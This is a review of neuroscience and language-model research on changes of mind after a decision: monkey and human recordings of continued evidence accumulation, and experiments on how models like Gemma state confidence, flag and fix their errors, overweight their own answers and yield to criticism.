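A single neuron's activity is too noisy to show a decision reversing on one trial. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, therefore recorded from 100 to 250 units at a time, each unit being one neuron or a few whose signals the electrode can't separate. They recorded from the prearcuate gyrus, a part of the prefrontal cortex, in two monkeys, and collected 20,938 trials over 15 sessions. On each trial, the monkey watched moving dots for 0.8 seconds, then waited for a signal before looking at a target.

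Their classifier works in the same way as many probes of language models. If p is the predicted probability that the monkey will choose the first target and rᵢ is the current firing rate of unit i, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢrᵢ.

Training finds the weights β that best predict the monkey's choices. The weighted sum of the activity is then an estimate of the decision variable. It is positive when the activity favors the first target and negative when it favors the second, and its size shows how strongly. Just before the signal to respond, the classifier correctly predicted the coming choice on 86% of trials, compared with 56% for a typical single unit.

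On a minority of trials, the estimate changed sign during the wait. Kiani and colleagues call these candidate changes of mind. They are better described as wavering than as reversals like those in the human dot task, because the monkey had not yet committed to a choice by moving its eyes. They could also be noise in the classifier, particularly since even a tiny change of sign counted.

To check this, Kiani and colleagues used the variation in the length of the wait. Short and long trials are identical until the earliest possible signal, so if the estimate predicts choices well on trials that end early, it probably also shows what the monkey would have chosen at that moment on a longer trial. The estimate was 76% accurate for the shortest waits and 87% for the longest. Both are well above chance, but some apparent switches could still be errors in the estimate.

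The switches also behaved as an accumulation model predicts. They were rarer when the motion was strong, more often went from the wrong target to the right one, and became less frequent as the wait went on. Yet trials with a switch were no more accurate than other trials of the same difficulty. Presumably the monkeys switched mostly on trials that had started badly, so switching only restored their usual accuracy. Likewise, language models' answers after a reconsideration may be no better than their other answers, even if reconsidering helped.

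Wavering also occurs without a noisy display to interpret. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes two monkeys that had only one usable target on some trials and a free choice between two on others. A decoder trained on the one-target trials showed that most free choices formed quickly and held steady. In some free choices, though, the neural activity matched first one option and then the other, and in others it took a while to match either.

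In all these analyses, the researchers detected the switch after the session. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) estimated the decision variable while the monkey was still deciding, and used it to control the display. They recorded from 192 electrodes in the premotor and primary motor cortex of two monkeys, which answered by reaching for a target. Each estimate used the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity and was in log-odds, so a value of 3 meant odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance that the monkey would make the predicted choice.

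In the first experiment, the dots vanished as soon as the estimate reached a preset value, and the monkey had to answer at once. Across 5,876 trials, the share of choices that matched the prediction was, on average, less than 2 percentage points away from the share implied by the log-odds in each animal. The motion on the screen alone predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the estimate from that trial improved the prediction by more than 10 percentage points. So fluctuations that look like noise in a single trial reflect the animal's upcoming choice.

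In the second experiment, the computer stopped the dots once the estimate had clearly favoured one target and then clearly favoured the other. The 2,712 switches detected this way showed the same three regularities that Kiani and colleagues had found. Switches also came earlier when the motion was stronger. After a switch, one monkey's choices matched the estimate nearly as well as on other trials. For the other monkey, the average mismatch rose from 1.7 to 9.3 points, which suggests that the earlier preference still had some influence that the latest reading did not capture.

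Resulaj and colleagues linked human reversals to chance fluctuations in the late motion. Peixoto and colleagues found that fluctuations in the stimulus were not the main cause of swings in the estimate, even on trials with a switch. The two results are compatible, because the motion can have a small average influence while a lot of variation comes from inside the brain. Because of this internal variation, an observer who knew exactly what was on the screen would still fail to predict many of the switches.

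### Signals after an error

To study what happens after a person acts, Murphy and colleagues analysed electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, from 28 people. Colour words appeared one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. People had to press a button quickly when the word and its ink colour disagreed, and hold back when they matched or when the word repeated the previous one. On average, they failed to hold back on about 43% of the trials that required it. They pressed a second button when they noticed a mistake, which happened for 68% of errors.

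The main signal was the centro-parietal positivity, a voltage over the top and back of the head. Earlier work had shown that it climbs as evidence builds up and reaches a similar height when a person responds, whichever option they choose. It climbed in this way before the first button press, and climbed again after errors that the person went on to notice. This second climb was steeper when the person noticed the error sooner, but it reached about the same height regardless. After correct presses and unnoticed errors, the signal faded.

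Half of the second presses came more than 560 milliseconds after the word had vanished, too late for evidence still travelling from the eye to explain the climb in the signal. The climb was not simply preparation to press the second button either. Murphy and colleagues tested 12 more people and, in half the blocks, did not ask them to report errors. The signal still appeared, at a height between those for noticed and unnoticed errors, as expected if people noticed some of their errors and missed others.

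They also found a possible source of the later evidence. Theta, a rhythm of 2 to 7 cycles per second, grew stronger over the front and centre of the scalp around the time of errors that people noticed. Researchers use it as an indirect measure of activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, an area near the midline that responds to mistakes and to conflict between possible actions. People noticed errors faster when theta was stronger, and theta predicted the speed of detection about 350 milliseconds earlier than the centro-parietal signal did. The steepness of the second climb partly accounted for the link between theta and detection speed, as expected if the frontal area were supplying evidence to the centro-parietal signal.

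Across the 28 people, stronger theta also correlated with stronger evidence of error, as estimated by an accumulation model, at 0.51. These findings are correlational, and Murphy and colleagues leave open whether the frontal area supplies evidence of an error or affects the process in some other way. By 120 milliseconds before the wrong press, both signals already differed between errors that people would notice and errors they wouldn't, so some of the self-correction was under way before the mistake was complete.

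### New evidence and the frontal lobes

EEG gives good timing but locates activity only roughly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which are slow but show where activity occurs. In a scanner, 22 people judged the direction of a patch of moving dots, saw a second patch moving in the same direction, and then rated the chance that their first choice had been right. A rating below 50% counted as a change of mind. Changes of mind occurred on 14.8% of trials when the second patch's motion was weak and 18.4% when it was strong. People earned more for high confidence in a correct choice and for low confidence in a wrong one, which helped to separate confidence from the reward they expected.

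In the posterior medial frontal cortex, activity increased with the strength of the evidence in the second patch if the first choice was wrong and decreased if it was right. So the activity followed how strongly the new evidence counted against the choice, whichever direction the person had picked. It had no detectable relation to the evidence in the first patch. Activity in outer parts of the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, followed the final confidence rating and statistically accounted for some of the new evidence's influence on confidence.

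This suggests that the medial area evaluates the new evidence and the anterior areas turn that evaluation into a level of confidence. But the two roles aren't fully separate. A wider search found that the medial area also accounted for part of the link between evidence and confidence, and the difference in how the medial area and one of the anterior areas responded to the second patch was only borderline significant (p = 0.054). Because the second patch provided new evidence, the experiment also can't show what the brain does when it has only the original evidence.

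### Electrodes inside the human brain

Goueytes and colleagues recorded from inside the brain, so they could tell both when and where activity occurred. They analyzed data from 21 of the 24 patients recorded. They measured high-gamma activity (70 to 150 cycles per second), which roughly reflects how active the nearby tissue is. Of 414 recording channels in regions that might be involved, 102 responded to the dots. In 41 of these, activity rose more steeply on trials with faster decisions, as an accumulating signal should.

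Among those 41 channels, 9 tracked confidence in the 0.4 seconds before the hand moved and 11 in the 0.4 seconds after, with some overlap. Seven of the 11 were in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. When the researchers pooled the channels in each region, the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies near the midline and helps prepare movements, tracked confidence only before the movement, while the insula continued to track it well afterward. Their accumulation model produced similar patterns if accumulation stopped at the decision for the pre-supplementary motor area and continued past it for the insula.

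Goueytes and colleagues conclude that accumulation occurs in the pre-supplementary motor area before the decision and in the insula after it. This is plausible, but they couldn't test the difference between the two regions statistically, because doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons and no patient had enough responsive channels in both. The pooled results come from 7 accumulating channels in one region and 11 in the other. The earlier signal is also hard to interpret, because activity before the decision may differ between high- and low-confidence trials even if the person computed confidence afterward and that activity played no part in it.

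The patients reversed 9.64% of their choices. In several regions, including these two, activity before a reversal resembled activity before an ordinary first choice, so a reversal might be a second decision of the same kind. But only 14 patients had more than ten reversals, and the result disappeared when the analysis used only the accumulating channels. Goueytes and colleagues suspect that there were too few trials. The hand also changed direction at a reversal, so signals related to movement may have contributed.

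### One accumulator or a separate monitor

These recordings bear on a long-running dispute over whether reversals come from continued accumulation of evidence, as van den Berg and colleagues hold, or from a separate process that detects errors. According to Fleming, support for a separate process includes error signals in the medial frontal cortex and the difficulty people with frontal damage have noticing their own errors.

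Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, separate two questions in the dispute. The first is where the later evidence comes from. It could be the original sensory evidence, a memory of the stimulus (which may last several seconds), a sense of how long the decision took, or a signal of conflict between two actions. The second is what the later total measures. It could still be a total for left against right, in which case the brain has to take account of which option it chose before it can work out confidence. Or it could be a new total for "I was right" against "I was wrong", in which case evidence against the choice would push it toward "I was wrong" whichever option was chosen.

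Desender and colleagues simulated both kinds of total. The two kinds gave equally sensitive confidence ratings and error reports, even when the second responded only to evidence against the choice. The fact that van den Berg and colleagues' model fits behaviour well therefore doesn't rule out a separate process.

The EEG recordings are more informative. The centro-parietal signal climbs for either option, so it seems to follow the size of the total regardless of its sign. In the simplified dot task, if one left-right total continued after the choice, its size would average 1.4 after a correct choice and 0.3 after an error that the late evidence had corrected, because in the second case the total would have just crossed zero. The signal should then be larger after correct choices. Murphy and colleagues found the opposite, as the signal climbed after noticed errors and declined after correct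 presses. This fits a new total that measures evidence of a mistake.

But their task differed from the dot task. The errors were mostly hasty presses when people should not have pressed, and the word was easy to read, so conflict between pressing and not pressing could reveal the mistake. In the dot task, the person may have no better information than the dots. Fleming also notes that Murphy and colleagues asked for a separate report after a completed error, whereas people in the dot task could swerve during the movement. Fleming suggests that the frontal signal may matter more when people report an error after completing it.

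The intracranial results somewhat favour continuation. Some of the same channels accumulated evidence before the choice and tracked confidence after it, and none of the 102 responsive channels was more active after errors than after correct choices. But decisions in this task were slow and there was little conflict between responses, so one wouldn't expect a strong error signal. Each channel also records from many neurons, so a channel in the insula could pick up one group that accumulates evidence and a neighbouring group that estimates confidence.

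The fMRI results support the idea that the brain totals the evidence for a choice being right against the evidence for it being wrong. They don't require a separate source of evidence, because the second patch supplied that evidence. If the neurons that make the choice already contain information about its accuracy, as Zylberberg and Shadlen's result suggests, the brain needs no extra monitor to have some initial confidence, though it might still use one to revise that confidence.

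Choosing and evaluating the choice can also happen at different times. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, people saw a sequence of tilted patterns and judged which of two categories they came from. Behaviour and modelling showed that people often settled on an answer before the sequence ended but kept using later patterns to judge their confidence. *Distinct neural markers of evidence accumulation index metacognitive processing* (Stone, Mattingley and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes different EEG markers before and after simple visual decisions.

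Recordings from both monkeys and humans give good support to the idea that accumulation continues after the choice, but the claim that it is always the same left-right total now looks doubtful. Most of these findings fit Fleming's combined account, in which late sensory evidence and a fast frontal error signal both feed the later accumulation. However, the left-right total may still be enough to explain why a hand swerves in the dot task. Fleming proposes recording EEG during that task to measure how much the late evidence and the error signal each contribute.

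### Changing the evidence and changing the brain

A classifier can extract information from neurons even if the rest of the brain never uses that information. An area may also track confidence only because it receives a copy of a signal computed elsewhere. To establish what a signal does, researchers have to alter the signal and observe the effect.

In a third experiment by Peixoto and colleagues, the computer waited for the decision variable to reach a chosen size, added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of leftward or rightward motion, and then stopped the dots. The pulses changed the coherence by 2 percentage points for one monkey and 4.5 for the other, and it took more than 39,000 trials to measure their effects well. The pulses slightly shifted both the estimated decision variable and the monkeys' choices in the direction of the added motion.

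The same pulse had less effect when the decision variable was already large, even among trials of similar length. It also had less effect later in a trial, even when the decision variable was the same size. Neither difference should appear if the brain added up evidence without a limit. Peixoto and colleagues infer that the decision has a bound, beyond which new evidence has little effect, and that this bound falls over time.

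In the human results, evidence continues to matter after commitment. The monkeys may have differed because they could not correct a reach, and so had less reason to keep using the evidence. Another possibility is that motor areas stop responding to new evidence while other regions, such as the insula, continue to evaluate it. These recordings covered only the motor areas, so they cannot test this.

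The pulses changed what the monkeys saw but didn't manipulate their neurons directly. The results show that the decoded state predicts how much new evidence will affect the decision, but motor cortex might reflect that state without creating it. Kiani and colleagues describe the same limit in their prefrontal recordings, and say that explaining how the brain builds the decision variable or commits to a choice requires experiments that manipulate neurons.

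Some experiments have altered brain activity directly. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that altering premotor activity just before or just after a perceptual choice changes the confidence people report, which suggests that confidence depends partly on signals about the action. Goueytes and colleagues cite work in which stimulating the insula affected confidence. Together with the effects of frontal damage, these findings make it more likely that the areas identified by recordings contribute to self-evaluation. They don't settle whether one process or two produces reversals. To test that, researchers would need to disrupt the medial frontal cortex in the few hundred milliseconds after commitment. If people then noticed fewer errors but swerved as often as before in the dot task, noticing errors and swerving would depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

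## Experiments on language models after they have answered

The language-model experiments most like the human ones usually leave out the reasoning trace. The model gives a short answer, and researchers then ask how confident it is, whether the answer is right, or what it would answer now. As in the dot task, the model makes a clear first choice, and the researchers control everything it sees afterwards. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and various colleagues did most of this work, taking their designs and much of their theory from decision neuroscience. Their findings are mostly consistent with one another, but few other groups have replicated them.

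### A theory of judging one's own choices

Researchers dispute whether people detect errors in a choice using the same signal that produced it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of a task with two options, left and right. In each model, a signal X_act determines the choice (right if positive, left if negative), and another signal, X_conf, determines confidence.

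- In the first-order model, X_conf and X_act are the same signal.
- In the postdecisional model, X_conf is X_act plus further evidence, much like the continued accumulation in the dot task.
- In the second-order model, X_conf and X_act are separate noisy samples of the same fact, with a correlation of ρ. The person uses X_conf, together with the choice itself, to work out how likely the choice is to be right.

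In the first-order model, a person cannot detect their own error, because they always choose the option the signal favours and so their confidence never falls below 50%. In the other two models, confidence can fall below 50%.

Suppose that rightward motion gives both signals an average of +1 and leftward motion an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1 and ρ = 0.5. The two directions are equally likely, and the person has chosen rightward. If X_conf is −1, the chance of rightward motion given that signal alone is 12%. The person's choice is evidence that X_act was positive, which raises the chance to 35%. That is still below 50%, so the person should conclude that the choice was probably a mistake. If X_conf is 0, it favours neither direction, but confidence is 72% because of the choice alone.

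In the second-order model, people treat their own choices as evidence, so their confidence ratings should separate right answers from wrong ones better when they give them after choosing rather than before. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in another group's anagram experiment. The model detects errors best when X_conf has little noise and a low correlation with X_act. When the two signals are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, it reduces to the first-order model.

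### Confidence stored just after the answer

In a language model, the closest thing to X_act is the log-probability of the answer. If the model's stated confidence only reported that log-probability, that confidence would be first-order. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answered general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

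Kumaran and colleagues also wanted to know when the model works out its confidence. It might do so only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so if the model already represents its confidence at the line break straight after the answer, that representation can't be a response to a later request for a rating. The researchers intervened on the activations in several ways.

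- **Steering.** Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token after the line break did nothing.
- **Swapping.** The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers of similar confidence didn't have this effect, so the line break is probably not just storing what the answer was.
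- **Blocking.** Stopping the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

The model therefore seems to condense information about the answer at the line break and retrieve it when it gives a rating. With a longer prompt, blocking the retrieval step had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

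Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, did not change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is second-order. The results make it hard to argue that the language model only reports log-probabilities, but they don't exclude the postdecisional model. By the line break, the network has done more computation than it had when it chose the answer, and that extra computation could serve as the further evidence.

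The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes a trace before it answers. Swapping, probing and restoring activations again suggested that the line break held information about confidence. But wiping out the activations there had little effect, apparently because this information was also spread through the trace.

Some evaluation may also happen before the model answers. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models answered questions with four options and could sometimes abstain. At the last token before the answer, the activations already contained information about both the log-probability and the confidence the model would later state. Steering Gemma towards high confidence at that token made it abstain less often. A model can compare options listed in the prompt before it commits to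 one, which is harder when it has to come up with an answer itself.

### Whether a model notices its errors

In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) concluded that people rely on processing after a decision to judge their confidence and notice their errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link in Gemma 3 27B, using 7,227 TriviaQA questions and three prompts.

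1. The first prompt asked for a short answer and a confidence label, and forbade any reasoning.
2. The second showed the question and the model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model could reply only "Y" or "N".
3. The third showed the question, the answer and this verdict, and asked what the model believed the correct answer to be.

The model always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling could not have changed its answers. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Kumaran and colleagues' significance test implies that roughly 310 wrong answers became right and 40 right answers became wrong. In the simplified dot task, by comparison, more than a third of reversals changed a correct choice to a wrong one.

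The model flagged about 31% of its errors and less than 2% of its correct answers, for a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67. Kumaran and colleagues give a criterion of −1.34 for replying that an answer is correct, which is the same as +1.34 for flagging an error. So the model can tell its errors from its correct answers better than chance, but it is strongly biased toward calling its answers correct.

Log-probability and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But stated confidence was better at predicting which of its wrong answers the model would flag, with an AUC of 0.737, while log-probability was at chance, with 0.481. A second analysis in the same paper supports this conclusion, with AUCs of 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.530 for log-probability. The table uses the second set because it comes with a matching result for a probe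 that reads the activations at the line break. The AUCs for predicting flags cover wrong first answers only.

| What is being predicted | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma flags the error | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma's changed answer is right | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.614 |
| Whether Qwen 2.5 7B flags the error | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.917 |
| Whether Qwen's changed answer is right | not given | 0.528 | 0.679 |

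The line break comes before the request for a verdict, so most of the information that determines the verdict was present before the model read any instruction to check its answer.

The advantage of stated confidence varies between models and tasks. Over all of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, log-probability predicted the verdict slightly better than stated confidence did (0.750 against 0.703). When Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another, stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.567 for predicting which errors Gemma would flag, but the probe still reached 0.813.

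### Whether this requires a second-order signal

Kumaran and colleagues also argue from theory that a first-order system could never conclude that its answer was wrong, because a model that always writes the most probable token has, by definition, more confidence in its chosen answer than in any other.

This works for two options but not for general-knowledge questions, which have many possible answers. Suppose a model gives 30% to "Lisbon" and no more than 10% to any other city. It will answer "Lisbon", but if it had access to those probabilities, it should also say the answer is probably wrong. It couldn't name a more likely city, but the second prompt doesn't ask for one. Fleming and Daw derive the 50% floor on first-order confidence for choices between two options, and it doesn't apply here.

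So the case for a second-order signal has to rest on the data. Log-probability failed to predict which errors the model would flag, which is good evidence for such a signal, but average log-probability is only a rough measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. A model may divide its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", which lowers the log-probability of each without any doubt about who the person is. A fairer test of the first-order account would add up the probabilities of all the ways to write an answer and compare the total with that of the nearest rival.

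The 0.737 for stated confidence has another possible explanation. The confidence label and the verdict are both replies to a question about the same answer, so both might depend on the model's general readiness to stand by what it said. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes this plausible, because it found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

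When there are only two options, the first-order signal does quite well. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, studied models that can read images. They measured the gap between the scores, or logits, that a model gives to its two possible answers:

LD = ℓ_A − ℓ_B = ln(p_A / p_B).

This is the log-odds of one answer over the other, but the implied probabilities usually need recalibrating to match how often the model is right.

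The models judged which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more round or more angular. If the gap behaves like the decision variable in the dot task, the models should be right more often when the gap is larger, even among equally hard images. As images get easier, the gap should also grow on correct answers and shrink on errors, because clear evidence rarely leads to a wrong choice, and when it does, the total is usually only just on the wrong side.

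Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed both patterns in all three tasks. Three other models did too, except in one case where the gap on errors stayed flat. Qwen also showed both patterns when it compared the populations of two cities from memory, although it was right only 61.8% of the time. In a harder test, with questions about blurred scenes containing several objects, a larger gap still meant a better chance of being right, but the gap no longer shrank on errors. This result is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right way to measure evidence in such scenes.

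When Qwen could withhold its contrast judgements after answering, it withheld 87.7% of them. Of those it kept, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% of its original answers. The size of the gap predicted which answers Qwen would withhold (AUC 0.840) slightly better than the difficulty of the image did (0.796). So in this task, the signal behind the choice also accounts for much of the later self-evaluation.

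That doesn't rule out a second evaluation. Fleming and Daw showed that all three of their models can produce opposite trends for correct choices and errors, so we can't use this pattern to choose between them. The most likely explanation of the two sets of results is that the signal behind the choice is a fairly good basis for self-evaluation when a language model picks between two options, but misses much of what determines the verdict when the model must produce the answer itself.

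### Whether the new prompt explains the better answers

The rise from 75.5% to 79.2% is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks. The first prompt forbade reasoning but the third did not, and the second answers often contained some. A model allowed to reason might answer better even if it had detected no error in its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that without random sampling, an improvement must come from the model's evaluation of its answer, but a different prompt can also change which answer is most probable.

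The study lacks the simplest control, which would use the wording of the third prompt without showing the earlier answer or the verdict, but another of its experiments is a rough substitute. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and these were shown to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma then judged and corrected them in the usual way, and its final answers were right 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of wrong answer. So Gemma can reach about 79% without an answer of its own to evaluate, and the change of prompt could explain much of the gain. The comparison isn't exact, because it covers only some of the questions and a wrong answer from another model may help by ruling out one possibility.

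The model changed 97% of the errors it had flagged and 27% of the errors it had endorsed, so the new prompt alone doesn't explain which answers it changed. But the third prompt also contained the verdict, and a model that had replied "N" might offer a different answer just to be consistent with that text. A written "wait" could influence the rest of a trace in the same way. Kumaran and colleagues could separate the effect of the written verdict from that of the judgment behind it by showing the model the opposite of its real verdict.

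Gemma's verdict on its answer was closely linked to whether it revised that answer, but almost unrelated to whether the revision was an improvement. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the error.

### Which errors the model can fix

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers. Log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did not predict which changes would succeed. The probe predicted this weakly but statistically reliably, with an AUC of 0.614.

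The probe did much better on wrong answers written by GPT-4o, scoring 0.81 to 0.86. But these answers were easier to correct because Gemma had already answered most of the questions correctly. The probe may have been detecting whether Gemma could answer the question correctly rather than whether it could correct its own mistake.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information at the line break. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the input for each word of the answer with an average taken from other questions, which removed the answer's identity from the model's input. The model's d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They next used activation patching, restoring the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, although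 a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. As with brain recordings, a classifier may find information that the system doesn't use.

The model also stores this information outside the line break. Wiping out the activations at the line break alone had no effect. Wiping out those at the last token of the answer at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and wiping out both reduced it to 0.31, so each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

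Patching can't fully settle whether the line break holds a finished evaluation or just enough information about the answer for later layers to evaluate it afresh. The swapping experiment makes a stored evaluation more likely, because it moved confidence from one question to another. However, it measured confidence ratings, not verdicts.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use this signal to trigger backtracking partway through a trace. This is a hypothesis, since neither model in the error-detection study was writing such reasoning traces. To test it, researchers would have to find the signal after the model proposes an answer in a trace, change it, and see whether the model became more or less likely to reconsider.

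### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

In the second-order model, people treat their own choice as evidence. Language models seem to do something similar, and to give that choice too much weight. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also gave advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy of from 50% to 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden.

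People can't easily forget what they have just chosen, but a language model's only record of its answer is the text in the prompt. The researchers could therefore measure the model's confidence in its first answer, hide that answer, and see what the model would choose when the prompt didn't show it.

Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden from it and 13.1% when they were shown. Without advice, it changed about 12% of its hidden answers, going by the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report, and none of those it was shown. The 12% came from random sampling and the new wording of the prompt, so that many apparent changes of mind can occur with no new evidence.

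Seeing its own answer also made the model overconfident. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly ideal. Showing it the answer raised its confidence to about 21 percentage points above the ideal, although this gave it no new information about the city.

In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown. The experiment in which they attributed the answer to a different model showed that the tendency to stick to an answer depends on the model taking it to be its own.

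Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, independently found a similar effect in six open-weight models. They took multiple-choice questions and placed a possible answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. On average, the models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. The researchers tested all four options, including ones the model would not have chosen. So confidence rises even for answers the model didn't produce, as long as the conversation presents them as the model's own.

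This may help explain why Gemma endorsed so many of its own errors in the error-detection study. On the same 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of the most plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. But a model's own errors are also the ones it finds most convincing, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the label from that of the answer. The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolates the effect of the label by comparing identical answers.

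Models also gave too much weight to disagreement. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed 85.0% of the answers it couldn't see and 39.2% of those it could. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer, who would combine the first confidence p with the adviser's accuracy q by Bayes' rule. After disagreement, the probability that the first answer is right should be

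p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

If the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, the model changed its confidence after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. A change that large would lower its confidence from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch answers. After agreement, the change was close to the right size, at 1.10 times what it should have been.

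The model overreacted most clearly to advisers with a stated accuracy of 50%. With two options, their advice is no better than a coin toss, and an ideal observer would ignore it. Yet when the model's first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. If the adviser was 70% accurate, an ideal observer would switch when its own confidence was below 70%, but the model tended to switch unless it was at least 96% confident.

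### Comparison with human biases

People also favour answers they have already given. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided which side of a boundary some dots were moving towards, then estimated the exact direction. Their decisions strongly biased their estimates. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for the tendency to favour something because one has chosen it. In people too, this bias depends on believing that the choice was one's own.

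The second-order model offers a reason for such a bias. When a decision-maker can't fully recover the evidence behind a choice, the choice itself is a useful clue to that evidence. The clue is less useful to a language model, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can work out the answer again. The model's confidence was about right when it couldn't see its answer, so seeing the answer made it overconfident.

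Gemma's overreaction to criticism, however, is the opposite of human confirmation bias. Confident participants in Rollwage and colleagues' experiment took little notice of motion that contradicted their first choice, whereas Gemma gave contradictory advice more than twice the weight it deserved. Even when Gemma could see its own answer, disagreement moved its confidence about twice as far as it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer.

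These experiments don't rule out confirmation bias in models altogether. When Gemma could see its answer, its confidence was usually above 90% already, which left little room for agreement to raise it. Advice is also a different kind of evidence from moving dots, because it comes from another party, and a model may have learned to defer to people who disagree with it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could have taught models to do this, though they didn't test models without that training. Deference alone doesn't explain all the results, since it would probably make models overreact to agreement too.

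## How often written reconsideration changes or improves an answer

Kumaran and colleagues mostly used a new prompt to ask models to review short answers. Other researchers read the text of long reasoning traces, mark where a model reconsiders, and check whether the answer changed and whether it was right. This method can cover many models, but it can't show what caused a revision.

### First answers and final answers

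Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model picked out the candidate answers in each trace, line by line, and a program marked each one right or wrong. A reflection is the text between two successive candidates. It is confirming if both candidates are right or both are the same wrong answer, and corrective if the first is wrong and the second is right.

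More than 90% of reflections were confirming, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective. The pattern held for every model. One reason is that the extractor recorded every restatement of an answer, so two nearby sentences that gave the same result counted as a confirming reflection. Cheng and colleagues also found traces that repeatedly propose the same answer.

These percentages are shares of reflections, not of traces, so they can be very low even when reflection corrects many of a model's errors. On Math500, the easiest set, the model Qwen3-8B produced 6.9 candidate answers per trace, or about six reflections. Its first candidate was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, which requires at least 5.2 corrections per 100 traces. Those corrections could be less than 1% of all the reflections, yet they cut the model's errors by two-thirds.

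The next table shows Kang and colleagues' results, averaged over the eight models. AIME and AMC are American school competitions. The last column gives the net fall in errors from the first candidate answer to the final one.

| Problem set | Candidates per trace | First candidate right | Final answer right | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
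| AMC | 4.6 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 4.8 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 5.6 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Models reflect more on easier problems, which Kang and colleagues find counterintuitive. Reflection also removed a larger share of errors on Math500, an easier benchmark, than on the others. Errors on easy problems are probably more often slips, which a second look can catch, whereas checking won't help much if the model doesn't know how to solve the problem.

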